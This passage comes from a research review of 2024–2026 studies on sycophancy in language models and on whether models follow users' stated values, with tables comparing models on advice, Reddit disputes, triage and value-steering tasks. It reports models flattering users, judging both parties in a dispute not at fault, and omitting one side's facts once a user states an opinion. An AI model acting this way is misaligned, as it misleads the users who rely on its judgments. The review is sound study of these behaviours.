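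A user's identity and opinion together moved models by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, well short of the 6.6 to 10.5 points that the separate shifts would add up to. The worked example assumed that effects add in log-odds, but researchers who combine signals from a user can't assume that effects on stance scores also add. Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona. The persona changed the starting stance of a model's comments but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user then moved it. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, where the strength of a model's default and the influence of a user's suggestion could change separately.

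Language models assigned the scores, and on a sample of 100 comments the average of their scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings. Still, the differences between the models tested are large enough to remain even if the scores are quite noisy. *Pander Score* (2026) also found large differences. On one version of its measure of deference, the scores of 18 recent models on political claims ranged from 12 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 95 for Grok-4-1-fast.

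### Personalisation and the model's role

If models agree with users to win their approval, knowing more about a user might help them do so. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested this on nine models and five datasets in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They generated 500 personas from random combinations of traits such as age, education and personality, and added one to each prompt. The personas contained no opinion on the question. A judge model then compared each reply written with a persona to the one written without it. The percentages below are shares of these comparisons, so 50% means the persona made no difference.

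On requests for personal advice, the judge found the personalised reply more emotionally validating 66% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time. The persona seems to have given models information they could use to diagnose the problem differently. On questions about whether a user had behaved badly, validation and hedging rose by similar amounts, while acceptance of the framing (51%) and the assignment of blame (50%) barely changed.

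Debates produced the opposite result. A model defended a position, and the user replied only "I strongly agree" or "I strongly disagree", without giving an argument. Attaching a persona made the model's next reply more open to the user's position 70% of the time. In the one model that Kelley and Riedl checked, irrelevant extra text did not have this effect, but a bare list of demographic facts did. On factual questions, personas did not systematically increase sycophancy.

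Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. An adviser who knows you well can tell you that you are asking the wrong question, whereas a peer who knows you well has more reason to avoid disagreement. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred the roles from the datasets instead of assigning them, and the datasets also differ in topic, format and the behaviour that the judge scored. The results do show that the same information about a user can make a model more independent in one setting and more accommodating in another.

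Kelley and Riedl wrote one of the five datasets themselves, and it comes close to testing how models treat a user's values. Each scenario gives the user a long-term goal and an immediate preference that conflicts with it, such as wanting to get fitter safely but also wanting extreme workouts now. One copy of Qwen3-235B defended the goal for ten rounds while another, playing the user, argued for the preference. The defender gradually shifted toward the preference. Telling it about the user's traits made no significant difference, but it gave in more often when the user's arguments drew on invented personal experience. A goal gives the model a standard for judging the user's requests, though not a ranking of values, and the model increasingly abandoned that standard under pressure. Some of this may have been sensible, since the instructions allowed the defender to reconsider and a user's experience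 can be a real reason to do so. Random personas are also a crude substitute for real users' conversation histories.

### When both sides ask for support

The tests described so far compare a model with itself. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also compared models with people. The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice and used a judge model to label the models' replies and replies from human advisers.

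| Reply to a request for advice | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

They ran the same comparison on 2,000 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case. On average, models showed the three behaviours 46 percentage points more often than human commenters did.

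It is hard to attribute these gaps to sycophancy alone. People go to that forum for blunt verdicts, and it is easy to be warmer than a stranger's top-voted comment. Cheng and colleagues use the human replies as a practical baseline and leave open how an ideal assistant would behave.

Their other test needs no human baseline. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,591 Reddit conflicts, in which readers had sided with the person posting, from the other party's point of view. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives an example in which a teenager is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with coworkers. Each model had to judge each version as "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole". On average, models answered "Not the Asshole" to both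 versions in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and September 2025, and several of the models are now old. More recent evidence suggests that measuring only the first reply may understate the problem. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) presented both sides of romantic disputes to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash and found modest differences at first between the replies to the two sides. The differences widened in follow-up turns, when the models also became more likely to endorse the user's moral position. The increase was much smaller for Gemini 3 Flash.

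Supporting both sides is evidence against models adopting user values, because a set of priorities should sometimes go against the person who holds it. Suppose the mother and the teenager both believe that family duties come before personal enjoyment, and that this priority counts against the mother. A model that applied it would have to rule against her whichever of them was asking. A model that judges each of them not at fault when they ask is following the speaker's side of the dispute. A consistent priority of the model's own would also produce one verdict. Consistent with this, when Cheng and colleagues trained models toward single values such as honesty or responsibility, the models judged both parties not at fault less often. The model trained toward responsibility did so in only 23% of conflicts.

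The inference has gaps, however, because the users in these stories don't state their values, and the mother and the teenager might rank duty and enjoyment differently. A model that guessed at each user's values and applied them could support both without contradiction. A cleaner test would have both parties state the same value framework before telling their stories. The forced choice is also a problem, because someone who thinks neither party did anything terrible has to answer "Not the Asshole" twice, which the test counts as sycophancy.

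Each story is also slanted. Only the mother's version, for example, calls the evening "much-needed". The verdicts might therefore differ because the accounts differ, even if the asker's identity has no effect on the model. Data from Cheng and colleagues suggest that this matters. When they rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict, GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 67% to 68%. If deference to the person asking were the main cause, taking the user out of the conflict should have lowered these rates more.

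### When agreement is reasonable

A model can be right to change its answer after hearing the user's opinion, since the opinion may be evidence. It may also be a request for a viewpoint. For example, someone who explains their politics and asks for comments on a news story may want an analysis that addresses their concerns. In the identity conditions, Fu and colleagues told models that they were writing for a user with a particular background, and a human columnist with the same brief might well adapt to the reader.

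Many tests do not separate sycophancy from justified changes of answer. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the SycEval benchmark for counting every change of answer after a rebuttal as sycophancy, even when the rebuttal justified the change. In Kaur's *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), four older models rated political claims on a scale from −2 to 2, with and without an argument for or against the claim. The arguments moved average ratings by about 0.5 to 1.4 points, usually in the direction of the argument. Kaur reads this as a sign of sycophancy, but open-minded readers also respond to arguments.

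One way to test whether a model treats a user's opinion as evidence or defers to the user is to attribute the same opinion to somebody else. If the model treats the opinion purely as evidence, it should matter little whether the user or a stranger holds it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probabilities in three kinds of task, including judging whether an action was moral. It compared prompts with no opinion, with a named third person's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. The figures below are average changes in log-odds.

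| Model | Adding a third person's opinion | Making it the user's opinion instead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04 | 1.16 |

The last column shows the part of the shift that evidence can't easily explain. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it would move an estimate of 50% to about 52%. For the smallest Llama, it would move the same estimate to 76%, but that model's figure dropped to 0.35 when Atwell and colleagues sampled several answers per question. The user effect is therefore real, but small in the two commercial models. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the shift that would count as sycophancy in a simple before-and-after test is just as strong when the opinion is a stranger's.

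Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They added a false claim to factual questions that the models could answer correctly, and varied the source they attributed it to. Models followed the user's unsupported claim more often than a friend's, but far less often than a professor's or a textbook's. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the professor's.

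The study also varied who would see the answer. In one condition the user would read it and could reply, and in the other only a private grader would see it. Both prompts stated that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions, and a separate task confirmed that the models understood who would read the answer and could act on that information. This is evidence against the view that models agree in order to please the user. It is weaker evidence against the habit version of the approval explanation, because a habit of giving weight to what users say would persist even when the user wouldn't see the answer. The result also fits the imitation explanation.

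A model that resists users' suggestions may resist suggestions from any source. In a related comparison where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also much less willing to accept a good correction.

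These experiments with frontier models used factual questions, where evidence has an obvious meaning. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested moral dilemmas and found that models' responses to a suggested view depended on how far it was from their own. Eight models rated 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different rating. Models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the suggested rating was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. A model that valued agreement for its own sake would have moved toward distant views as readily as nearby ones. The pattern is consistent with a roughly constant push toward the suggested view and a default view that is harder to overcome the further away the suggestion is. But every suggestion came with an argument, so the experiment can't show how models respond to an opinion stated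 without one.

No single design rules out every innocent explanation for a model's agreement with a user. Comparing the model's responses to the same opinion from the user and from a third person controls for the opinion's value as evidence, provided that the two people seem equally well informed. Other experiments have users state opposite opinions. A bare opinion is weak evidence about whether cats are better than dogs, so a model that agrees 93% of the time with whichever side the user takes is giving that opinion far too much weight. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) asks the model for its position before the user disagrees, which shows whether the model abandons an earlier position, but not whether it is wrong to do so.

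A prompt that asks for a verdict or a correct answer, as in the Reddit test and the private-grader experiment, is needed to rule out that the model took the user's opinion as a request for a viewpoint. Fu and colleagues asked for commentary, so their models could have taken it that way. The opinions in their prompts argued only from facts already in the news item, so they added no new evidence. Even so, the share of comments that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28% when the user gave an opinion. Adapting to a reader might justify a change of emphasis, but leaving out the other side's facts is harder to justify.

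*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem of slanted stories in the Reddit test. It uses 60 disputes, and in each, both parties' accounts derive from the same fixed set of facts. It measures a model's support for one position, such as washing the dishes straight after dinner, when the prompt calls it "my" opinion and when the prompt calls it "their" opinion. Because the position and the facts stay the same, any extra support for "my" opinion comes from attributing it to the user.

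## Experiments in which users state their values

The worked example used $v$ for the effect of a user's stated priority on a model's choices. In 2024, an instruction to put particular values first had the opposite of its intended effect on a model, while a different instruction worked every time in 2026. The difference may come partly from the models, since the newer ones are far more capable, and partly from how the researchers worded the request.

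### An early failure

The first well-known result, from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), was discouraging. GPT-4 wrote 1,360 everyday dilemmas for the study, each with two possible actions, and listed the values behind each action. In one, a guest at a friend's dinner dislikes the food. Eating it respects the friend's effort, while admitting the dislike is honest. A model's choices over many dilemmas show which values it favours.

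The steering test used GPT-4-turbo and principles from OpenAI's Model Spec. For each principle, Chiu and colleagues identified supporting and opposing values, then wrote a system prompt favouring each side. For "Protect people's privacy", one prompt favoured privacy and the other favoured openness. Both moved the model toward privacy. For "Don't try to change anyone's mind", both prompts moved it toward understanding and respect for autonomy, even though one favoured conformity and authority. Chiu and colleagues concluded that users can't effectively steer the model's priorities through system prompts.

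Only the second case looks like the model keeping its default despite a request. In the first, GPT-4-turbo favoured transparency over privacy by default, so the privacy prompt succeeded against the default and the openness prompt backfired, which none of the explanations for resistance predicts.

The most likely reason is that both cases rest on very few decisions. Before steering, the privacy score came from 14 selected values. The other score came from five values, each selected once, so changing one decision could have reversed it. GPT-4-turbo is also several generations old. The result is useful mainly as history, because it helped establish the idea that models keep their own priorities.

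### Requests that conflict with the default

In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) ran a much larger test and recorded each model's default choice before asking it for anything. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text and can plan a robot's actions. The dataset has 8,707 household scenes, each with an AI-generated image, a description of the robot's task and about seven possible actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could mop the floor, which puts safety first, or try to comfort her, which puts her feelings first.

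Language models wrote the scenes and labelled every action with one of ten norms, such as safety, privacy, efficiency and honesty. Each of ten vision-language models chose an action for each scene five times, with the options shuffled, and its most frequent choice counted as its default. The models leaned toward safety and accommodating people's routines, and away from privacy. Han and colleagues then used a new prompt to tell the models to prioritise a particular norm, and counted a choice as correct if the action carried that norm's label.

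| Requested norm | Accuracy of the ten models | Accuracy of random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the default | 65–80% | about 35% |
| Conflicts with the default | 13–25% | about 20% |

Han and colleagues found that these models did about as well on conflicting requests as they would have by picking actions at random. The results on matched requests alone would have made the models look fairly easy to steer.

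That comparison slightly understates the request's effect on the models. A model that ignored the request would mostly repeat its default action rather than choose at random, and the default is always wrong when the request conflicts with it. Qwen3-VL-2B followed 78% of matched requests and 18.5% of conflicting ones. If it had ignored every request, repeated its default action about two-thirds of the time and otherwise picked at random, it would still have scored 78% on matched requests, but only about 7% on conflicting ones. This estimate is crude because a model's variation isn't really random, but it suggests that the request had some effect. In the terms of the worked example, $v$ was above zero but far too small to overcome the default.

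All ten are open models, and most have between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. Han and colleagues did not test general-purpose commercial models such as ChatGPT, so we can't infer from their result how a café owner's assistant would respond.

### Can the models work out what the value implies?

Han and colleagues tested part of the ability explanation by showing the models an action and asking which value it most directly served. When a model answered correctly, its accuracy on conflicting requests was higher, but still only 16–29%. Misreading the action therefore can't explain most failures.

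To follow the request, however, the model also has to compare about seven actions and choose between them according to the requested norm. A small model might recognise the value behind a single action but lose track when comparing several, so the recognition test weakens the ability explanation without refuting it.

Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 70% of the scenes, showing it the correct action for each requested norm. On scenes it had not seen, its accuracy on conflicting requests rose from 18% to 78%. Its accuracy on all requests was also 78%, so conflict with the old default made almost no difference. The original failure was evidently not due to a hard limit on what a network of this size can do.

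What the training added is less clear. The model may have learned to put the user's priority ahead of its own, or it may have learned how this dataset labels household actions, which would be an ordinary gain in skill. Learning the general habit should also have made it much better at following other values in other settings, but it improved only a little. On a test that asks for the response that best fits a named value, its accuracy rose from 48% to 53.5%. A questionnaire scored how far the requested value moved the model's self-ratings in the direction seen in people, and that score rose from 0.215 to 0.281.

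Most of the gain was therefore specific to the household task. This fits the ability explanation better than the approval explanation, which predicts a broad improvement. But the training used correct answers rather than ratings of the replies, so it doesn't test whether ratings caused the resistance. Experiments that give reward models a user's profile address that question more directly.

Han and colleagues also tested requests that named a narrow value, such as protecting an item labelled as allergy-sensitive, instead of a broad norm such as safety. These requests come closer to naming the wanted action, so accuracy should have improved greatly if the measurement explanation were right. Accuracy on conflicting requests rose for all ten models, but only by about six percentage points on average, to 16–31%. It remained far below accuracy on matched requests, so vague wording can't be the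 main reason these models failed.

### Playing a role with one supreme value

Large recent models can look very different. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) based the test in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Power, for example, is opposite universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. They wrote scenarios around 12 conflicting pairs. One scenario involves a dam that would secure a country's regional dominance but devastate ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o then scored each reply from 1 to 6 for how strongly it expressed a given value.

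In one experiment, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max received an added instruction to act as someone "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", followed by one of the ten values and its definition. The named value ranked first among the ten in all 20 combinations of model and value. Without the instruction, it had ranked first in only two of them. GPT-5.2, for example, had ranked hedonism tenth and power ninth.

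This is the clearest evidence against a general claim that models resist users' values, but the instruction differs from the café owner's request in two ways. It changes who the model pretends to be, whereas the owner wants advice that respects the owner's priorities. It also removes the need for trade-offs, because a person with one supreme principle never has to weigh it against anything. The owner puts honesty above comfort but still cares about comfort, and would presumably like the missing wages mentioned without contempt.

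The measure is also lenient. A ranking shows that the named value came first but not by how much. A model playing a person obsessed with power will talk about power, so a judge that scores how strongly replies express a value will rate that reply highly.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stakeholder's role in the dispute. In the dam scenario, for example, a model might argue as a national strategist or as an environmentalist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the reply expressed the value most strongly when the role favoured it, less strongly with no role, and least when the role opposed it. The average difference between the favouring and opposing roles was about 2.5 points on the six-point scale.

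A role of this kind specifies which side the model should take, so it resembles a stated opinion more than a value framework. The result therefore fits the measurement explanation, since recent models readily argue for a side once the prompt assigns one. But human debaters can also argue for an assigned position without believing it or adopting its values.

### Rankings of several values

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *ValueFlow*, come closer to studying a user who cares about several things at once. They asked ten models to answer as a person who holds or rejects one of 32 values, either strongly or slightly. A judge model scored each reply by ranking it against reference texts that express the value to different degrees.

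When the prompt set levels for five values together, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the reply. Values the model was instructed to reject mostly moved toward neutral instead of turning negative. A conflict with the top value could also override an instruction to express another value more. When universalism was the top value, for instance, models sometimes expressed less conformity than usual despite an instruction to express slightly more.

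Models therefore seem better at following the top of a ranking than the rest of it. That may be enough for "honesty above comfort", which ranks only two values. A user with a longer list would get advice based mainly on the first item.

The ten models also differed greatly when the prompt named a single value. Kim and colleagues sorted them into three groups.

- Phi-4 and Claude-4-Sonnet were hard to steer, especially when asked to reject a value.
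- Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral-3.1 moved moderately.
- Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4 moved a long way in both directions.

The models in the first group stayed close to their defaults on benevolence and universalism even when prompted to strongly reject those values, while those in the last group moved substantially.

These differences don't follow capability, so the ability explanation can't account for them by itself. Gemma-3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, was among the easiest to steer, while Claude-4-Sonnet, a leading commercial model of its generation, was among the hardest. (Gemma-3 was also the judge, which might have affected its own score.)

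The design explanation fits the Claude-4-Sonnet result better. A developer might well train a model to stay benevolent even when prompted not to be, but the result doesn't show that anyone did so deliberately. Human text and human raters probably favour benevolence too, so the imitation and approval explanations also predict a strong benevolent default. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test harmless priorities that no developer has a reason to protect, such as a preference for bluntness.

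### Acting on a value without endorsing it

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models endorse the values they act on. They prompted all ten models to evaluate each value twice, inviting affirmation in one prompt and criticism in the other. GPT-4o scored the replies from −2 for criticism to +2 for endorsement.

Even when the prompt invited praise, the average scores for power and conformity were slightly below zero, at −0.06 and −0.11. Yet GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max had both put power first when told to act as someone who lived by it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a gap between complying with a value and endorsing it.

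Four values stayed positive on average even when the models were invited to criticise them. Universalism averaged +0.79 and self-direction +0.57, and neither fell below zero in any model. Security and benevolence averaged just above zero. The remaining six values, including achievement and tradition, turned negative in all ten models.

The gap suggests, but does not show, that the role changed the models' behavior while they played it without changing their usual evaluations. Scores of −0.06 and −0.11 are practically neutral, and they are averages over ten models, while the test of acting on a value used two. GPT-4o may also rate power low, as the other models do, and give lower scores to praise of it.

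The gap may not matter to a user, since adopting user values concerns only behaviour. Endorsement matters if it predicts whether the behaviour lasts once the instruction is no longer in the model's context, which these experiments don't test.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's default values depend on the setting. They compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their replies to concrete conflicts. Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the conflicts for all ten models, and conformity ranked lower for nine. When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice, security rose and hedonism fell in all ten. A researcher who relied on the questionnaire would therefore sometimes misjudge which targets conflict with a model's default. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the default in the same scene as the request.

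### Real people's priorities

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used the priorities of real people, whereas the experiments described so far used values supplied by researchers. They selected 152 contrasting profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, each of whom had answered 57 questions covering 19 values. They also had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, 25% of the requests for personal advice contained such a conflict.

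The experiment compared several ways of telling a model about the user. One prompt described the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Another gave the complete profile, with a priority level for each of the 19 values. A third named only the values that mattered for the question. To choose them, Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored each value as

$$s = u \times r$$

where $u$ is how far the user rates the value above or below their own average, and $r$ is its relevance to the question, which a separate model judged as 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose someone asks about a promotion that would mean missing family dinners. If they rate achievement 1.2 points above their average and caring for family 0.3 points above it, and both are fully relevant, the scores are 1.2 and 0.3. A passion for nature scores zero because it has no bearing on the question. The prompt named the two values with the highest scores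 and also listed relevant values that the user considers unimportant.

GPT-4o-mini judged which values each reply expressed. The figures below are correlations between the user's ranking of the relevant values and the ranking expressed in the reply. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| What the model knew about the user | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
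|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Demographics made almost no difference, whereas in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, a description of the user's political group shifted some models' answers considerably. A model can move toward what a group is assumed to think without getting closer to what a particular member cares about.

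Selected values worked better than the full profile, although the full profile contained more information. The ability explanation fits this result, because a model given the full profile has to work out which of 19 values bear on the question, while a model given selected values can skip that step. The shorter prompt also gave more direct instructions about what to put first and what to play down, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of selection. Still, some of the apparent resistance to a user's values may be difficulty in finding the relevant ones.

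Prompting did not fully remove the default. Poole and Jahanbakhsh got further by combining the selected values with changes to the Llama model itself. Adding value-specific signals to its internal activity raised the correlation to 0.48, and training a small add-on for each value raised it to 0.52. The stronger methods reduced quality somewhat. A judge model's average score for the reasoning fell from 4.0 out of 5 with no personalisation to 3.4 with the add-ons, although human raters' scores fell less, from 4.1 to 3.9.

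The replies matched some users much better than others, and were worst for people who prioritize self-enhancement, which covers achievement, status and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe these values as the hardest to steer toward and suggest that they conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults.

That description mixes up where a model starts with how far it moves. When the researchers grouped users by their top value, the Llama model without personalisation did worst for two groups, each with a correlation of −0.04. Naming the selected values improved those correlations by 0.27 and 0.30, compared with 0.24 for users overall, so the prompt had at least as much effect for the users whom the default served worst. The replies to these users still ended up a poorer match because they started from a lower correlation. In the worked example, this would be a large default advantage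 with an ordinary $v$.

In a separate study, 51 participants rated how strongly replies expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Naming the selected values raised the average rating for those values from 4.44 to 4.62, a small increase that a user might struggle to notice. Ratings for other values did not change, so the steering affected only the intended values. The ordinary replies had already discussed the selected values at some length, which left limited room for higher ratings.

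### Mentioning a value and acting on it

A model fails the café owner if it opens with "Since you value honesty" and then praises the plan. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) looked for a similar failure in medical advice. Four models recommended treatment for two patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. Each case included either one of 12 statements from the patient, such as "I want to maximize longevity", or no stated preference. The models also rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

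Whenever the models received a patient's values, they all reported acknowledging them. On average, their recommendations moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13–27% of the largest possible shift. (The paper also gives this as 3–7%, which contradicts its own figures.) Basu concludes that the models refer to patients' values without adjusting their advice in proportion.

The perfect acknowledgement rate means little, because the prompt told the models to integrate the patient's preferences and made them fill in a true-or-false field on whether they had acknowledged those preferences. The averages are also hard to interpret, because they include statements with no obvious bearing on how aggressive treatment should be, such as a wish to hear all the options, and statements that agreed with what the model already recommended. Two statements from opposite ends of the same trade-off are easier to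 interpret.

| Model | Rating with no preference stated | Size of shift: longevity first | Size of shift: quality of life first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Claude and Gemini recommended cautious treatment by default. Their recommendations rose from 2 to about 4 when the patient put longevity first, but hardly changed when the patient put quality of life first, because they were already near the bottom of the scale. GPT-5.2 started on the aggressive side and shifted more when the patient preferred gentler treatment. The models therefore shifted most when the patient's value conflicted with their default, whereas simple resistance to user values would have made them shift least in those cases. A low average shift can hide this pattern.

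Whether a shift of two points is enough depends on what the patient should have been offered, which no clinician judged. The models produced the ratings themselves. The study used two cases and one run per condition, so a single odd reply could change any figure in the table. It is a pilot and gives no firm estimate of how often medical models neglect a patient's values.

Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive, in the heart case only. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. Asking it to score each treatment against those values increased the shift from 17% to 23% of the maximum. Neither change was statistically significant. If the second result holds up, it would suggest that working through what a value implies for each option makes models more responsive, and that repeating the value back adds little.

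### When steering works

Across these experiments, a conflict between a user's stated values and a model's defaults is not enough to predict that the model will fail to adopt the user's values. The small vision-language models usually failed when the two conflicted. Recent general-purpose models often shifted substantially toward the user's values, although some changed little when prompted to reject benevolence or universalism.

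It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the models and how much from the request, because nobody has given GPT-5.2 the household scenes or told the small vision-language models to act as someone with a single supreme principle. The experiments also measure outcomes on different scales, and none uses the change in log-odds that would allow a direct comparison with stated opinions. Most of the tests measure one reply to one explicit request, so they do not show what happens over several turns or when a user mentions a value in a single passing sentence.

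| Models | Form of request | Relation to default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (Chiu and colleagues) | System prompt favouring one group of values | Matched and conflicting | Opposite prompts moved choices the same way, on very few decisions |
| Ten small vision-language models (Han and colleagues) | One named norm | Matched | Followed 65–80% of the time, mostly because of the default |
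| The same ten models | One named norm | Conflicting | Followed 13–25% of the time |
| Qwen3-VL-2B after fine-tuning | One named norm | Conflicting | Followed 78% of the time |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max (Zhang and colleagues) | Role with one supreme value | Named value not already first in 18 of 20 cases | Named value came first every time |
| Phi-4 and Claude-4-Sonnet (Kim and colleagues) | Role that strongly rejects benevolence or universalism | Conflicting | Stayed close to the default |
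| Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4 | The same role | Conflicting | Moved substantially |
| Ten models (Kim and colleagues) | Levels for five values at once | Mixed | Top value dominated, and rejected values mostly faded toward neutral |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Poole and Jahanbakhsh) | Full profile of 19 values | Varied by user | Match with the user's ranking rose from 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two relevant values, plus values to play down | Varied by user | Match rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and stayed lowest for self-enhancement |
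| Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro (Basu) | Patient's statement putting longevity first | Conflicting | Rating moved from 2 to about 4 out of 5, in two cases |

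## Experiments that test opinions and values together

Models seem to yield to users' opinions in Fu and colleagues' study and to resist users' values in Han and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different models, tasks and scales.

Experiments that state a user's opinion give the model the answer the user wants, whereas experiments that state a value require the model to work out what the value implies and then act on it. A weak response to a value could come from a failure at either step. Even in research on values alone, results depend on the method. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Rozen and colleagues, who found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

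The measurement explanation attributes the asymmetry to differences of this kind. Testing it requires experiments that test opinions and values in the same way, or that vary how much the model has to infer.

### Naming an option and naming a value

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to three tasks. In the triage task, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The second task uses BBQ, a set of questions for detecting social bias. In one question, a grandmother and her grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone, without any information that would settle it. The third task uses 358 everyday dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, the dataset behind the discouraging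 steering result of 2024. In one, an injured footballer must decide whether to play in a decisive match.

The researchers asked a model each question with no cue, then with a cue favouring one side, then with the same cue reworded to favour the other. In the triage task and BBQ, the cue names a group that appears in the options, as in "I personally would prefer to save young people" or "I personally think the answer involves elderly people." In the dilemmas, it names a value, as in "I personally would prefer the option that prioritizes courage." The footballer's options are "Play the match" and "Sit out the match", so the model has to work out which is courageous.

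Besides these user preferences, Blandfort and colleagues used six other kinds of cue, including emotional appeals, survey results and sets of three examples in which the favoured side always won. They tested models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

The table gives the average size of the change in a model's choices. A backfire is a statistically significant change in the opposite direction to the cue.

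| Task | What the cue names | Shift, one-sentence cues | Shift, all seven cues | All seven cues, in log-odds | Backfires among significant effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | A group | 13.0 points | 15.0 points | 1.09 | 17.7% |
| BBQ | A group | 19.3 points | 17.7 points | 0.89 | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | A value | 15.4 points | 12.3 points | 0.60 | 0.2% |

Repeating the questions without a cue changed the choice rates by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so random variation can't explain these shifts.

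One-sentence cues had a larger effect on the dilemmas than on triage and a smaller one than on BBQ. If models readily followed opinions but resisted values, the effect on the dilemmas should have been far smaller than on the other tasks. The figures also overstate how well the cues worked on the tasks with named groups, because a backfire adds to the average size of the shift just as a success does. The average choice rates that Blandfort and colleagues report give a net movement toward the named group, across all seven cues, of about 12 points on triage and 14 on BBQ. Backfires were so rare on the dilemmas that the 12.3 points there hardly change.

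Values look weaker when the shifts are measured in log-odds, partly because two kinds of cue, role-play and sets of examples, had little effect on the dilemmas. Even without adjusting for this, the largest log-odds shift is less than twice the smallest, whereas $a$ was almost four times $v$ in the worked example.

### Backfires and strong defaults

Models pushed back against named groups far more than against named values, the reverse of the expected asymmetry. GPT-5.2 was the most extreme. Without reasoning, it moved against the user's cue in 73% of its significant effects on BBQ and 75% on triage, while DeepSeek almost never did. When choosing between young and old people, GPT-5.2 saved the young 57% of the time without a cue, 90% when the user preferred saving the young, and 70% when the user preferred saving the old. Ten rewordings of the cue produced the same pattern.

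When models wrote out their reasoning on triage, backfires typically came with arguments about fairness or discrimination. Developers have good reason to train models not to favour one social group over another, but no obvious reason to train them against courage. The design explanation therefore fits these backfires well, although it was meant to explain resistance to values.

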